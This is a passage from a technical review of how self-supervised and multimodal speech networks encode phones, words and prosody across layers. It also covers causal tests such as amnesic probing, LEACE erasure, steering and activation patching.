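Training with pictures seemed to help networks distinguish phones. A visually grounded codebook had an ABX error of 15.0 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for an audio-only network with a codebook, trained to reconstruct the sound of the same captions. The two codebooks carried about the same amount of information per second, but the networks also differ in design and training goal, so the pictures may not account for the whole gap.

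*Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (2021) compared four ways of scoring such codes against phonemes. The scores broadly agreed, but results diverged when the evaluation used three-phoneme sequences that differ in one phoneme, as ABX tests usually do. The codes matched phonemes moderately at best. The paper advises against relying on ABX alone, which some earlier work had done.

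### Networks that see the speaker's lips

Phonetic information is less of a by-product in a lip-reading network than in one trained on photographs and spoken captions, because a video of the speaker's face shows how the sounds are made, while a photograph shows what the caption is about. Lips are especially informative about place of articulation, which distinguishes [b] from [d], for example. *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings* (2017) combined audio and lip movements in a network whose only supervision was whether two recordings contained the same word.

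Papadopoulos and Harte (2025), in *Interpreting the Role of Visemes in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, probed AV-HuBERT, which receives both video of the face and sound. Their labels were visemes, groups of phonemes that look alike on the lips. The sounds /b/, /p/ and /m/ share one viseme, for example. For each viseme in a set of recorded talks, they averaged the middle third of its frames and trained an MLP with 200 hidden neurons to choose among 14 classes. Accuracy rose through the 12 layers and was highest in the last:

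| Input | Accuracy in the last layer |
|---|---|
| Video only | 69.5% |
| Video and audio with loud background voices | 84.8% |
| Video and clean audio | 93.3% |

Clean audio raised the F1 for /f/ and /v/, an easily visible group, by only 0.06 on average across layers. The gain was about 0.34 for a group of mostly hidden sounds that includes /k/, /g/ and /n/, and about 0.41 for the vowel of *bird*, which was rare in the data.

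These are viseme scores, so a probe gets full marks for finding the right group even if it cannot tell /b/ from /p/. The improvement with audio probably still reflects phoneme information, because knowing the phoneme is enough to know the viseme. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, Papadopoulos and Harte saw the cluster for /f/ and /v/ split by phoneme once the network had clean audio. But they had no untrained baseline, and their version of AV-HuBERT had already learned to transcribe speech from 433 hours of labeled video, so its last layer should be good at identifying sounds.

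*Leveraging Visemes for Better Visual Speech Representation and Lip Reading* (2023) computed a silhouette score for AV-HuBERT's vectors of Persian phonemes. The score was 0.34 before extra training on visemes and 0.36 after, so the visual groups were only moderately distinct and the training made little difference.

### Learning from sound and pictures together

Infants hear far more speech than they can connect with something in view. Khorrami, Cruz Blandón and Räsänen (2023), in *Computational Insights to Acquisition of Phonemes, Words, and Word Meanings*, combined the two kinds of learning in one network. One part of the training goal was that of wav2vec 2.0, and the other was matching captions with images:

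$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{audio}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{image}}$$

The data were 742 hours of captions that people had read aloud. Khorrami and colleagues followed three abilities during training. For phonemes they used an ABX test. For words they synthesized 89 items from an early vocabulary list in 20 versions each, and measured what share of a recording's 19 nearest neighbours were the same word. For meaning they tested whether the right image or caption was among the ten nearest. The table gives the final scores, with the best layer in brackets:

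| Training | Phoneme error | Word score | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly audio ($\alpha=0.1$) | 5.2% (8) | 0.71 (8) | 0.76 |
| Equal weights ($\alpha=0.5$) | 5.1% (8) | 0.52 (8) | 0.75 |
| Mostly images ($\alpha=0.9$) | 5.1% (8) | 0.65 (7) | 0.74 |
| Audio alone, then equal weights | 6.9% (2) | 0.83 (6) | 0.80 |
| Equal weights, then audio alone | 6.2% (8) | 0.57 (8) | 0.42 |

Training on audio alone first gave the best word and retrieval scores. It also made phonemes clearest in layer 2 and words clearest in layer 6, while under the other training schedules both were clearest at or near layer 8. The layer where phonemes are clearest thus depends on the order of training as well as the type of network.

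With higher image weights, the word score peaked after three or four passes through the data and then fell. Khorrami and colleagues suggest that the network came to favour words for visible things over other words on the list, such as *help* and *all gone*. The final scores only partly fit this explanation, because the network with the highest image weight had a higher word score than the one with equal weights.

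At every setting, phoneme scores rose first, then word scores, then retrieval scores, with considerable overlap. Khorrami and colleagues conclude that the order in which abilities appear reveals little about the learner's objective. This is a useful caution for research on infants, because theories that start from speech sounds predict this order, but a network trained mainly to connect speech with the world might also produce it.

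The experiment does not fully establish that last point, because no run used the image goal alone. Even at $\alpha=0.9$, the network was also learning to predict hidden audio, which by itself improved the phoneme score quickly. The tests may also favour phonemes. In the 2017 study, plain MFCCs were enough to get 72 percent of ABX triples right, whereas a network cannot match captions with images before it has seen any pairs. Part of the phonemes' lead could therefore come from information already present in the audio.

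### How far the results apply to infants

These experiments are good evidence that a learner does not need to know phonemes or cut speech into words before connecting speech with what it sees. Networks with different designs learned to do this from both synthetic and real speech, and information about phones and words increased as they learned. Khorrami and Räsänen present this as an argument about what is possible, and they take no position on whether people have discrete units in their minds.

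The amount of speech used to train these networks is much closer to an infant's experience than its content is. Khorrami and Räsänen trained on roughly 400 hours of synthetic captions or 895 hours of real ones, and they estimate that an infant hears about 1,000 hours of speech directed at children by the first birthday. Every caption describes its picture, but caregivers do not narrate everything a child sees. The networks also pass through the same data many times, and nothing they do affects the speech they receive next.

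Some simulations have used more realistic input. *A computational model of early language acquisition from audiovisual experiences* (2019) trained a network on about 3.5 hours of speech recorded around infants and found early signs of word and phoneme learning. But it replaced the camera images with labels for the object the infant was attending to, which removes much of the difficulty. Räsänen also describes a 2025 study in which he and Khorrami adjusted the captions so that 80 common objects were named about as often as in infants' homes. With two to six months of such experience, the network learned words from the sparse pairs of words and images only if it had first learned from audio alone.

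That failure counts against the strongest version of the latent language hypothesis, in which pictures could guide the whole process from the start. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which infants first learn the patterns of speech by listening and then use what they see to learn words. Räsänen notes that no simulation has yet combined real audio and video from children's daily lives on a realistic scale.

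## Comparing layers, training stages and models

In visually grounded networks, the layer where phonemes are clearest depends on the architecture and the order of training. Networks that learn from audio alone, or from audio and text, vary in similar ways. Researchers usually compare networks by running the same probe on every layer and plotting the scores by depth.

### Reading a curve of scores

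When probe scores are compared across layers, the peak is the highest of many noisy scores, so which layer comes out best depends partly on chance. Rahul and colleagues had 49 scores for each property they tested in Gemma, one for the embedding output and one for each of the 48 layers. They therefore also reported the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak, and the unbroken range of layers around the peak that reach at least 95 percent of its score.

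For frames that mostly contain a single phone, the phone probe peaked at layer 11 with a macro-F1 of 0.646 and a standard deviation of 0.0074 over five folds. Layer 10 scored within one standard error of that peak ($0.0074/\sqrt5\approx0.003$). Layers 8 to 11 all reached at least 95 percent of the peak score, so this range describes the result better than layer 11 alone.

Some models score almost the same at every layer. *VocSim* (2025) tested all 32 layers of a Whisper encoder on whether a recording's nearest neighbour has the same content. Choosing the best layer typically improved the score by less than 1 percent. Such similar scores may mean that every layer encodes the property about equally well, or that the test cannot detect the differences between layers.

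When a linear probe's score drops in the last layers, the network may still encode the property in a form that the probe misses. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* adds that attention can spread information about a phone or word to other frames, where a probe of the unit's own frames will not find it.

The heights of the curves for two properties are not directly comparable. In Gemma, pitch reaches an $R^2$ of 0.93 and phone identity a macro-F1 of 0.65, but these are different measures, so the gap does not show that Gemma encodes pitch better than phone identity. Even two F1 scores can differ because one task has fewer categories, cleaner labels or a more lenient scoring rule. It makes more sense to compare where the curves peak, as long as both peaks are clear.

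Rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 does not solve the problem:

$$\tilde s_l=\frac{s_l-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

Here $s_l$ is the score at layer $l$. After rescaling, a curve that rises from 0.05 to 0.06 looks the same as one that rises from 0.05 to 0.90. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* plotted its curves this way for 24 speech encoders. It reports that phoneme scores peak at 21 percent of the depth in Conformers, which add convolutions to every transformer layer, and at 49 percent in ordinary transformers. But each encoder's best phoneme accuracy was only 6 to 17 percent. Always guessing the most common phoneme would score about the same on LibriSpeech, where a linear probe on HuBERT reached 87 percent.

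When probes perform this badly, their scores may peak at almost any layer. In the same study, scores for two versions of Whisper's largest model, which have identical architectures, peaked at 25 and 80 percent of the model's depth. These phoneme scores are therefore weak evidence for a difference between Conformers and transformers, though the difference may be real.

### wav2vec 2.0 before and after learning to transcribe

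*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, an early study of layer profiles, used CCA to compare each transformer layer of wav2vec 2.0 with the convolutional output that enters the transformer. The similarity fell towards the middle layers and then rose again. The paper likens this pattern to an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. The resemblance makes sense because wav2vec 2.0 is trained to pick out the hidden convolutional output at each masked frame.

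Between these two ends, the paper describes a hierarchy that runs from acoustics through phones and word identity to word meaning. In the smaller model, the levels after acoustics peaked in nearby layers. Phone information was highest around layers 6 and 7, word identity followed a similar curve, and meaning peaked at layers 7 and 8.

A 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of audio separated the properties more clearly. Its phone information peaked at layer 11, dipped, and peaked again at layers 18 and 19. Information about word identity stayed high from layer 12 to layer 18, and information about meaning was highest in layers 14 to 16. A model of the same size trained on 960 hours showed no dip, so the paper attributes the dip to the larger training set.

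Further training on transcripts changed the top layers most. These layers no longer reverted to resembling the input, and word information increased in layers 19 to 24 of the larger model. Phone information did not always increase, perhaps because the network was now being trained to output letters.

These results suggested that the original top layers were a poor starting point for transcription. To test this, the researchers gave the top layers of the smaller model new random weights before training it on transcripts. With 10 minutes of transcribed speech, resetting three layers cut the word error rate from 49.0 to 44.1 percent. With 10 hours, resetting one layer cut it from 11.3 to 10.9 percent. These lower error rates support the interpretation of the late drop without relying on a probe.

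Masking also affects the results for the last layers. wav2vec 2.0 is trained to predict only masked frames, but probing studies normally leave the audio unmasked. When the 2021 study masked some frames and analysed only those, the last two layers held more phone and word information than they did with unmasked audio, and all the other layers held less. Ordinary probing may therefore exaggerate how much of this information is lost in the last layers.

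### Nine kinds of structure in Dutch networks

De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained two wav2vec 2.0 models, two first-round HuBERTs and two second-round HuBERTs on the same Dutch recordings. The two models in each pair started from different random weights. After 100,000 updates, the researchers tested every layer for acoustics, phones, syllable types, syllable forms, word forms, word meaning, homophones, parts of speech and syntax.

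The homophone test was an ABX test with three words that sound the same, only two of which share a spelling. For syntax, the researchers trained a linear projection to make the distances between words match their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree, then measured the share of grammatical links it recovered.

The speech-trained networks generally encoded all nine structures better than a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on non-speech sounds. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, scores for acoustics, phones and syllables peaked one after another. Scores for word-level properties and syntax mostly peaked together at layer 7, and scores fell in the last layers. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that the order mainly reflects timescale. If it reflected abstraction, scores for a word's form should peak before those for its meaning.

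In second-round HuBERT, by contrast, phones, syllables and word forms stayed strongly encoded up to the last layer, while scores for meaning and syntax peaked earlier and then declined. If layers simply progressed from sound to meaning, the order would be reversed. The second round also had higher peak scores than the first on everything except acoustics.

The second network was trained on targets from a layer of the first-round network. That layer did no better than the non-speech baseline on parts of speech and syntax, so the second network must have learned much of this structure during its own training.

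To find out when each structure emerged, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its best-layer scores:

$$f(x)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(x-b)}}+c$$

Here $x$ is the number of updates, $b$ the midpoint of the rise and $k$ its steepness. They also noted when each score reached 95 percent of its maximum. In wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT, acoustics came first, then phones, syllables and words at roughly similar times, and finally parts of speech and syntax. In one wav2vec 2.0 model, scores for most structures passed the non-speech baseline after about 10,000 updates, but parts of speech took about 25,000 and syntax about 50,000.

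Within the loose group, scores for meaning and homophones sometimes levelled off before scores for word form. This does not fit a strict progression from concrete to abstract, but homophones can differ slightly in pronunciation, so the homophone test may partly measure form.

In second-round HuBERT, the structures developed more in parallel, with phones and syllables levelling off first. The layer that supplied the model's training targets also encoded these two structures best. When wav2vec 2.0 and second-round HuBERT were trained for another 100,000 updates, only the encoding of syntax improved consistently.

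The peaks formed between 10,000 and 50,000 updates. Further training made a property easier to decode in these networks but hardly moved its peak.

### Boundaries early, phoneme identity late

Two properties of the same phones can develop very differently. Tanibata and colleagues found these F1 scores at the best layer:

| Property and network | After 100 updates | End of training |
|---|---|---|
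| Phone boundaries, HuBERT | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 |
| Phone boundaries, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.79 |
| Phoneme identity, HuBERT | About 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Phoneme identity, wav2vec 2.0 | About 0.18 | 0.83 |

The boundary curves were also nearly flat across layers, with final F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.79. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that boundaries depend on local changes in the sound, which a network can pass on with little training. The scoring may also flatten the curves, since placing boundaries at regular intervals without using the audio could give a similar F1.

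Phoneme identity was initially clearest in layer 1 of both networks. In wav2vec 2.0, the peak moved to layers 7 and 8 within about 20,000 updates and stayed there. By the end of training, its last two layers scored only 0.72 and 0.69.

wav2vec 2.0 also seemed to learn phonemes faster, reaching 0.75 after 50,000 updates when HuBERT had reached 0.60. But each of its updates used 16.8 million audio measurements, compared with HuBERT's 4.4 million. After 50,000 updates, wav2vec 2.0 had processed about 14,600 hours of audio, counting repeats, and HuBERT about 3,800.

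The amount of audio probably does not explain the whole gap. By the end of its first round, HuBERT had processed about 19,000 hours, yet its scores for layers 1–3, 5–8 and 10–12 averaged no more than 0.67.

Tanibata and colleagues also tested pitch and stress, to see whether networks learn the melody of speech before its individual sounds. Absolute pitch was clearest in layer 1 at every checkpoint, with an $R^2$ of about 0.82 after 10,000 updates. Speaker-relative pitch (whether a frame was high or low for its speaker) was clearest in the middle layers and improved gradually. Absolute pitch therefore developed more like phone boundaries than like speaker-relative pitch. They conclude that a property's distance from the raw acoustics matters more than whether it belongs to melody or to individual sounds.

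### Why phonemes move up in HuBERT

HuBERT's second training round starts from scratch, so Tanibata and colleagues could compare the networks from the first and second rounds after the same number of updates (250,000). The two networks differ only in their training targets, which are clusters of MFCCs in the first round and clusters of activations in the second. Phoneme identity was clearest in layer 5 of the first network and layer 9 of the second, with both an MLP probe and a linear probe.

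The shift from layer 5 to layer 9 is less certain than it sounds. They trained each network only once, and layer 5 led the first network's other layers by less than 0.002. They therefore rely more on the average F1 of groups of layers:

| Layers | First round, 250,000 updates | Second round, 400,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5–8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 10–12 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The table shows a clear upward shift, but its two columns differ in training time as well as targets. The lowest layers barely changed, whereas more training alone might have raised scores in every layer.

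Huo and Dunbar (2025) compared the effects of training objective and iterative refinement in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*. In each of two training rounds, they trained one network with HuBERT's usual objective and another with wav2vec 2.0's contrastive objective, using the same clusters as targets for both. Each network was trained for 250,000 updates.

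The training round made a much larger difference than the training goal. With either goal, the CCA score for phonemes fell sharply after layer 9 in the first round but not in the second. Word scores peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 in the first round, and at about 0.66 in layer 9 in the second. Speaker information in the last layers decreased from the first round to the second.

To test whether the total amount of training explained this, Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for 500,000 updates, as many as two HuBERT rounds combined. Its profile still resembled that of first-round HuBERT. They suggest that the last layers turn abstract information back into the form the training targets require. HuBERT's first-round targets are MFCC clusters, which do not correspond closely to phonemes or words, so the last layers have to recover acoustic detail.

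The targets changed in number as well as in source, from 100 clusters to 500, so part of the upward shift in phonemes could come from the finer categories. A third round, again with 500 clusters but taken from layer 9 of the second network, raised the word scores further and left the phoneme scores about the same. The source of the targets therefore seems to matter for words, but neither study isolates its effect on phonemes. Training a second round with only 100 clusters would do so.

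### Whisper and audio language models

Whisper is trained to transcribe speech as pieces of words. Pasad found that phone information peaked in the middle of Whisper's encoder and fell slightly towards the end, while word information rose up to the last layer. This fits a progression from phones to words, with the top layers keeping the information needed for transcription.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found a less orderly pattern when it scored how well text could be decoded from Whisper's layers. The score fell to 0.16 at layer 16 and recovered to 0.26 at layer 31. Pasad averaged activations over words with known start and end times, whereas decoding text also involves putting the words in order, so the two curves need not match.

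Probing becomes harder when a language model receives the output of such an encoder. In the audio language model SALMONN, each vector that enters the language model covers 340 milliseconds, or three to four phones (*Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, 2025), so no single phone label fits it.

The encoder and the component that connects it to the language model also affect the curve. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that in Qwen2-Audio, the text score stayed at about 0.5 from the language model's first layer to layer 20, then fell to 0.29 at layer 31. In Ultravox, another audio language model, the score started at 0.03 and rose to 0.20. Much of this difference comes from what each language model receives, so the curves alone don't show that Ultravox's language model does more to turn sound into text than Qwen2-Audio's.

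Gemma 4 12B avoids this problem because it has no separate encoder. Its best scores, from the work of Rahul and colleagues, were:

| Property | Best layer | Layers within 95% of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | 3–4 |
| Loudness | 5 | 2–7 |
| Speaker | 6 | 3–8 |
| Voicing | 7 | 2–13 |
| Phone identity | 11 | 8–11 |
| Start of a word | 11 | 8–12 |

After its peak, the phone score fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48. The later layers seem to lose fine distinctions but keep some broad ones. Accuracy in recognising known speakers fell from 99.7 percent to 0.4 percent, which is about chance, while the probe for a speaker's gender scored 0.998 at both its peak and the last layer.

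Gemma's 40-millisecond frames often contain parts of two phones, which could have distorted the curve. Rahul and colleagues repeated the test on all non-silent frames and again found a peak at layer 11, with an F1 of 0.649. But 68.5 percent of those frames had already been in the cleaner set used for the first test, so the two tests were bound to give similar results. A probe trained only on the mixed frames would be a better check.

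The word-start result also needed a control, because a new word usually begins with a new phone. Rahul and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish word starts from phone changes inside words. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.85, also at layer 11, so it can do more than detect a change of phone, though it may still use stress or sounds that are common at the start of words.

It is less clear what replaces phones in the later layers of such models. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would output if it stopped there. Word-like content was clearest between 35 and 80 percent of the model's depth, but the words were often not those in the recording. With English audio, 38 percent of the top readings were in Chinese, and some were answers to a spoken question, so the readings are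 better evidence of concepts than of spoken word forms.

### One hierarchy from sound to word?

If all speech networks shared one hierarchy, information about acoustics, phones, syllables and words would peak in that order across the layers of every network. The evidence is most consistent for acoustic information, which peaks in early layers in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Gemma. In encoders this is partly by design, since the lowest layers are only a few steps from the audio.

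The order of the other levels depends more on training. In Whisper, phones are clearest in earlier layers than words. The same is true of the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 models, where syllables come in between. In the smaller English wav2vec 2.0, phones and words are clearest in nearly the same layers. In second-round HuBERT, phones and word forms are still clear in the top layers, after meaning and syntax have peaked. The Gemma results don't establish an order, because Rahul and colleagues tested for the start of a word but not for its identity.

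Two models related to HuBERT provide further evidence that training affects what the layers encode. Pasad found that phone information drops sharply in the last layers of VG-HuBERT, which learns from photographs, but not in those of AV-HuBERT, which learns from lip movements. Both keep more word information in their last layers than HuBERT does. Each model thus seems to keep the information that is useful for its training task.

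Even where word scores peak in later layers than phone scores, the network may not be building words out of phones. Identifying a word takes a longer stretch of audio than identifying a phone, and Meng, Goldwater and Tang found that the influence of surrounding frames in HuBERT grows up to about layer 7. Word-level scores also peaked around that layer in the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 and first-round HuBERT models. Wider context could therefore produce the same order in a network that learned phones and words independently.

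Researchers also have no agreed way to match layers between networks of different depths. Phones are clearest at layer 9 of 12 in Tanibata and colleagues' second-round HuBERT and at layer 11 of 48 in Gemma. These peaks are only two layers apart when counted from the bottom, but they are at 75 and 23 percent of total depth. A claim that phones emerge "in the middle layers" of these networks can therefore be true or false depending on whether depth is measured by layer number or as a share of the total.

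## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

Because a probe plays no part in the network's output, even a perfect score leaves open whether that output depends on the property. Decodable information can go unused for several reasons. It may be left over from the input, as when a recognizer's activations still carry the speaker's voice. It may accompany something else that the network does use. A probe for syllable position, for instance, can succeed on a network that uses only phones. Later layers may also ignore it. Suppose a probe reads a property from the direction $u$, and every later weight matrix $W$ that receives the layer's output satisfies $Wu=0$. Then, leaving normalization aside,

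$$W(h+\alpha u)=Wh$$

for any $\alpha$. Changing the property has no effect on the output, however well the probe reads it.

### Evidence from text models

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained a text network on data where a property could not help with the task, because every example had the same tense or the same grammatical number for the subject or object. They also trained the word vectors from scratch so that the property could not come from earlier training. Probes detected the property about equally well whether or not the task required it.

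Other experiments on text models have had mixed results. Belinkov describes a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, so the probe had found something the model used. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not always cause a large drop in performance. A result for one property is therefore weak evidence about another.

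The argument applies fully to speech, where information left over from the input is an even bigger problem because the audio already contains most phonetic distinctions. Baselines such as the non-speech network of de Heer Kloots and colleagues can show what information training on speech added, but not whether the network uses that information.

Ravichander and colleagues' design could be adapted to speech by training a recognizer on transcripts that spell every *p* as *b*. The recognizer would never need to separate /b/ from /p/, yet a probe could probably still do so from traces of the sound. Comparing the probe's score with that of a probe on an ordinary recognizer would show how much the score rises when the task requires the contrast.

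Use also depends on the network's task. A distinction that a recognizer needs for spelling may be irrelevant to HuBERT's cluster predictions.

### Cutting words short

The simplest test is to change the input and observe the output. Havard, Chevrot and Besacier (2019) did this in *Word Recognition, Competition, and Activation in a Model of Visually Grounded Speech*, using a network much like the one in which Alishahi and colleagues had found phonemes. The network had only received whole captions before, but Havard and colleagues gave it 80 isolated object names. For each name, they measured the share of the ten nearest images that showed the object. This share was at least 0.8 for 40 of the names.

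They then removed frames one at a time, either from the start of a word or from its end. On average, precision fell quickly when they cut the start, but stayed high for a while when they cut the end. For *giraffe*, removing the opening /dʒ/ lowered precision from 1 to 0, while the /dʒ/ and the vowel after it were enough to keep precision at 1. Havard and colleagues attribute this to the network's small vocabulary, in which few words begin alike. The last sounds of *giraffe* may therefore be decodable from the network even though its output does not need them, but nobody ran a phoneme probe on it.

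Some of the dependence on particular sounds came from training. As Havard and colleagues restored a word frame by frame, the trained network's vector moved towards its final value in sudden steps, with an average of 1.35 large steps per word, compared with 0.1 in an untrained network. Words also competed. When the network had received only the /miːt/ of *meter*, it retrieved images with *meat* in their captions, and once it received the final vowel, it retrieved images for *meter* instead.

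Havard and colleagues conclude that the network needs a word's first phoneme, but their results for *baseball bat* suggest another explanation. The fragment /bæt/ gave a precision of 0.9, while the longer fragment /ɔːlbæt/, which contains all of /bæt/, gave 0. Missing sounds cannot explain that failure, so the extra sounds at the start must have caused it. Removing the /dʒ/ from *giraffe* may have had a similar effect, because cutting a word creates an unfamiliar beginning as well as removing information.

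Changing the input can also show what a network does not use. Pouw and colleagues recorded "I think a quick ru[m] picks you up", where the speaker could mean *rum* or *run*. In one version, a preceding sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity favoured *run*. On average, the wav2vec 2.0 recognizer gave the intended consonant a probability of 0.14 with sentences that favoured it and 0.17 without them, so it apparently did not use the wider meaning.

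Tests that remove part of the audio cannot connect an effect to the property a particular probe finds, because removing the audio of a /b/ also removes its length, its loudness and part of the speaker's voice. Testing the property alone requires changing the network's activations.

### Removing a property

Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, removes a property from the activations and measures the loss on the network's own task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four things to check:

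- The activations contain the property.
- The network does worse without it.
- The loss is greater than after removing the same amount of random information.
- Adding the property back brings performance close to its original level.

Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe, removed the direction it used, and repeated this with new probes. For a direction $w$ of length 1, each step is

$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

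Many repetitions can remove other information along with the target. The 2025 paper therefore replaces the procedure with more precise methods, including LEACE.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* applied LEACE to two audio language models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. It removed information about text, since its aim was to find out whether these models transcribe speech internally. The erasure ran at nine layers at once, including while the models were writing their answers. The table gives accuracy in percent on sorting spoken news into four topics and judging whether a spoken review is positive or negative:

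| Information removed | Ultravox, topic | Ultravox, sentiment | Qwen2-Audio, topic | Qwen2-Audio, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 86.1 | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| First word of the transcript | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Character at each frame | 9.0 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Character counts | 5.9 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 35.5 |
| Pitch and loudness | 70.0 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 79.1 |
| Random directions | 78.9 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 79.5 |

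The paper concludes that the models need the text directions. But a model that had lost only the content of the recording could still guess, and would score about 25 percent on topics and 50 percent on sentiment. Scores of zero suggest that the models had stopped giving valid answers. The erasure also affected the words they were generating, so it may have destroyed their ability to write any answer. That damage would occur even if the models had not used text information from the audio.

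The random control does not rule this out. It removed 159 directions, as many as the first-word eraser. In a space of about 4,096 dimensions, 159 random directions hold roughly 4 percent of the variation on average, but the text directions may hold much more. A fairer control would remove directions that hold as much variation as the text directions. Erasing only at the audio positions and comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers would also reduce the problem.

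Even a precise target for removal can overlap with other information. In Qwen2-Audio, removing pitch and loudness lowered the score for decoding text by up to 0.25.

A small loss in performance is hard to interpret too. In Ultravox, a probe could hardly read characters from the first layer, so an eraser based on that probe could remove little there. LEACE also leaves any non-linear information in place. Despite these limits, the clearest sign of unused information is Ultravox's result on emotion in television dialogue. Loudness and, less accurately, pitch remained decodable up to the last layer, but removing both lowered emotion accuracy by only 3.1 points, from 40.8 percent.

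The network may also recover erased information from another source. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* found traces of a phone in the frames of its neighbours, so erasing /b/ from its own frames leaves those traces in place. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis in which Whisper's decoder acted mainly as a weak language model, so it could sometimes supply a word from the preceding text even if the encoder had lost one of the word's phonemes.

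*Do speech foundation models really learn words?* comes closest to testing whether a self-supervised model uses the phoneme information that a probe finds. It subtracted phoneme information from HuBERT's representations and tested what remained with a new word probe, but it did not measure HuBERT's own predictions.

### Moving activations along a direction

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations and leaves everything else in place:

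$$h'=h+\alpha d$$

A common choice for $d$ is the difference between the mean activations of two classes. If the network uses that difference, a larger $\alpha$ should push the output further towards one class, and a negative $\alpha$ should push it towards the other.

*Represented but Ignored* steered audio language models along directions for prosody, at a late layer and only at the position where the model produces its answer. The probability of the corresponding answer rose or fell as expected. The later layers can therefore respond to this signal, even though the models' ordinary answers express only part of it. But the activation at that position may already contain the answer the model is about to give, in which case the steering could have changed the answer directly, without affecting how the model uses prosody.

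*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem for emotion. It separates two parts of the activations, one aligned with the directions from which the model reads its answer and one containing emotion information outside those directions. In all ten combinations of model and data set, replacing the aligned part changed answers more than a random replacement did, by 0.018 to 0.363. Replacing the other part had much less effect, although probes could decode emotion from it.

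The effect of the outside information also depended on the layer. In Qwen2-Audio, it was strongest in the middle of the model, so a test near the output would have missed most of it. The same could happen with phones in Gemma, where Rahul and colleagues found the highest phone score at layer 11 of 48.

For phonemes, Choi and colleagues changed WavLM's activations in 3,000 TIMIT utterances and turned the results back into sound. They multiplied a direction for voicing by values from −5 to 5 and added it to the frames of a single consonant. For a [b], positive values made vocal fold vibration start earlier, and large ones extended it into the closure. Negative values delayed it, which made the sound more like a [p]. Directions for seven other features, including nasality and lip rounding, also changed the acoustics as phonetics predicts.

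These results show that the directions carry graded phonetic information, but not that WavLM uses it, because the sound came from a vocoder that Choi and colleagues had trained separately to convert WavLM's final layer into audio. Like a probe, the vocoder decodes WavLM's activations, but it outputs sound instead of labels. Large steps along a direction can also produce activations that no real recording would, so the result may partly reflect how the vocoder handles unfamiliar input.

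A network's own decoder gives stronger evidence. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, edited a small recurrent network that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. Its encoder reads a word into a single state $z$, and its decoder writes the word out again. To change one phoneme at position $p$, they computed

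$$z'=z+\phi(p)\odot(x_{\text{new}}-x_{\text{old}})$$

Here $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are vectors for the two phonemes, $\phi(p)$ adjusts the edit to the position, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In the best version, $\phi(p)$ shrinks and rotates as $p$ increases. An edit succeeded only if the frozen decoder produced the entire intended sequence. This version succeeded for 92.7 percent of edits that should produce a real word and 72.3 percent of those that should produce an invented one. Copying a separate subspace for each position from another word succeeded for at most 22.7 and 17.3 percent, respectively.

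Many failures came from edits meant to produce words that would be impossible in English. Excluding invented words with three-phoneme sequences absent from the training data raised the success rate from 72.2 to 86.6 percent. A failed edit can therefore mean that the intended output is unnatural for the network, even if the edit targets information the network uses.

The experiment shows that the decoder relies on phoneme identity and position, but the network received phoneme symbols as input, so it did not have to find phonemes in sound. Because Momeni and colleagues trained the adjustment $\phi$ to make the decoder produce the intended word, its success shows only that a suitable edit exists. Predicting the edit from a probe trained without the decoder would be a stronger result.

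### Swapping activations between recordings

Swapping, or activation patching, uses values that the network produced itself. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes three runs. The researcher saves the activations from one input, runs a contrasting input, and then runs the contrasting input again with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. The paper warns against creating the contrasting input by adding random noise. For speech, a natural alternative is to use pairs of recordings that differ in a single sound.

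Pouw and colleagues used this method to find out how wav2vec 2.0 restores an intended /n/. The recognizer transcribed the first word as *thin* in one recording of "thi[m] packet" but as *thim* in one of "thi[m] leaflet", where the following [l] would not turn an /n/ into [m]. They ran the *leaflet* recording again, replacing the output of one component at a time with that component's output from the *packet* recording.

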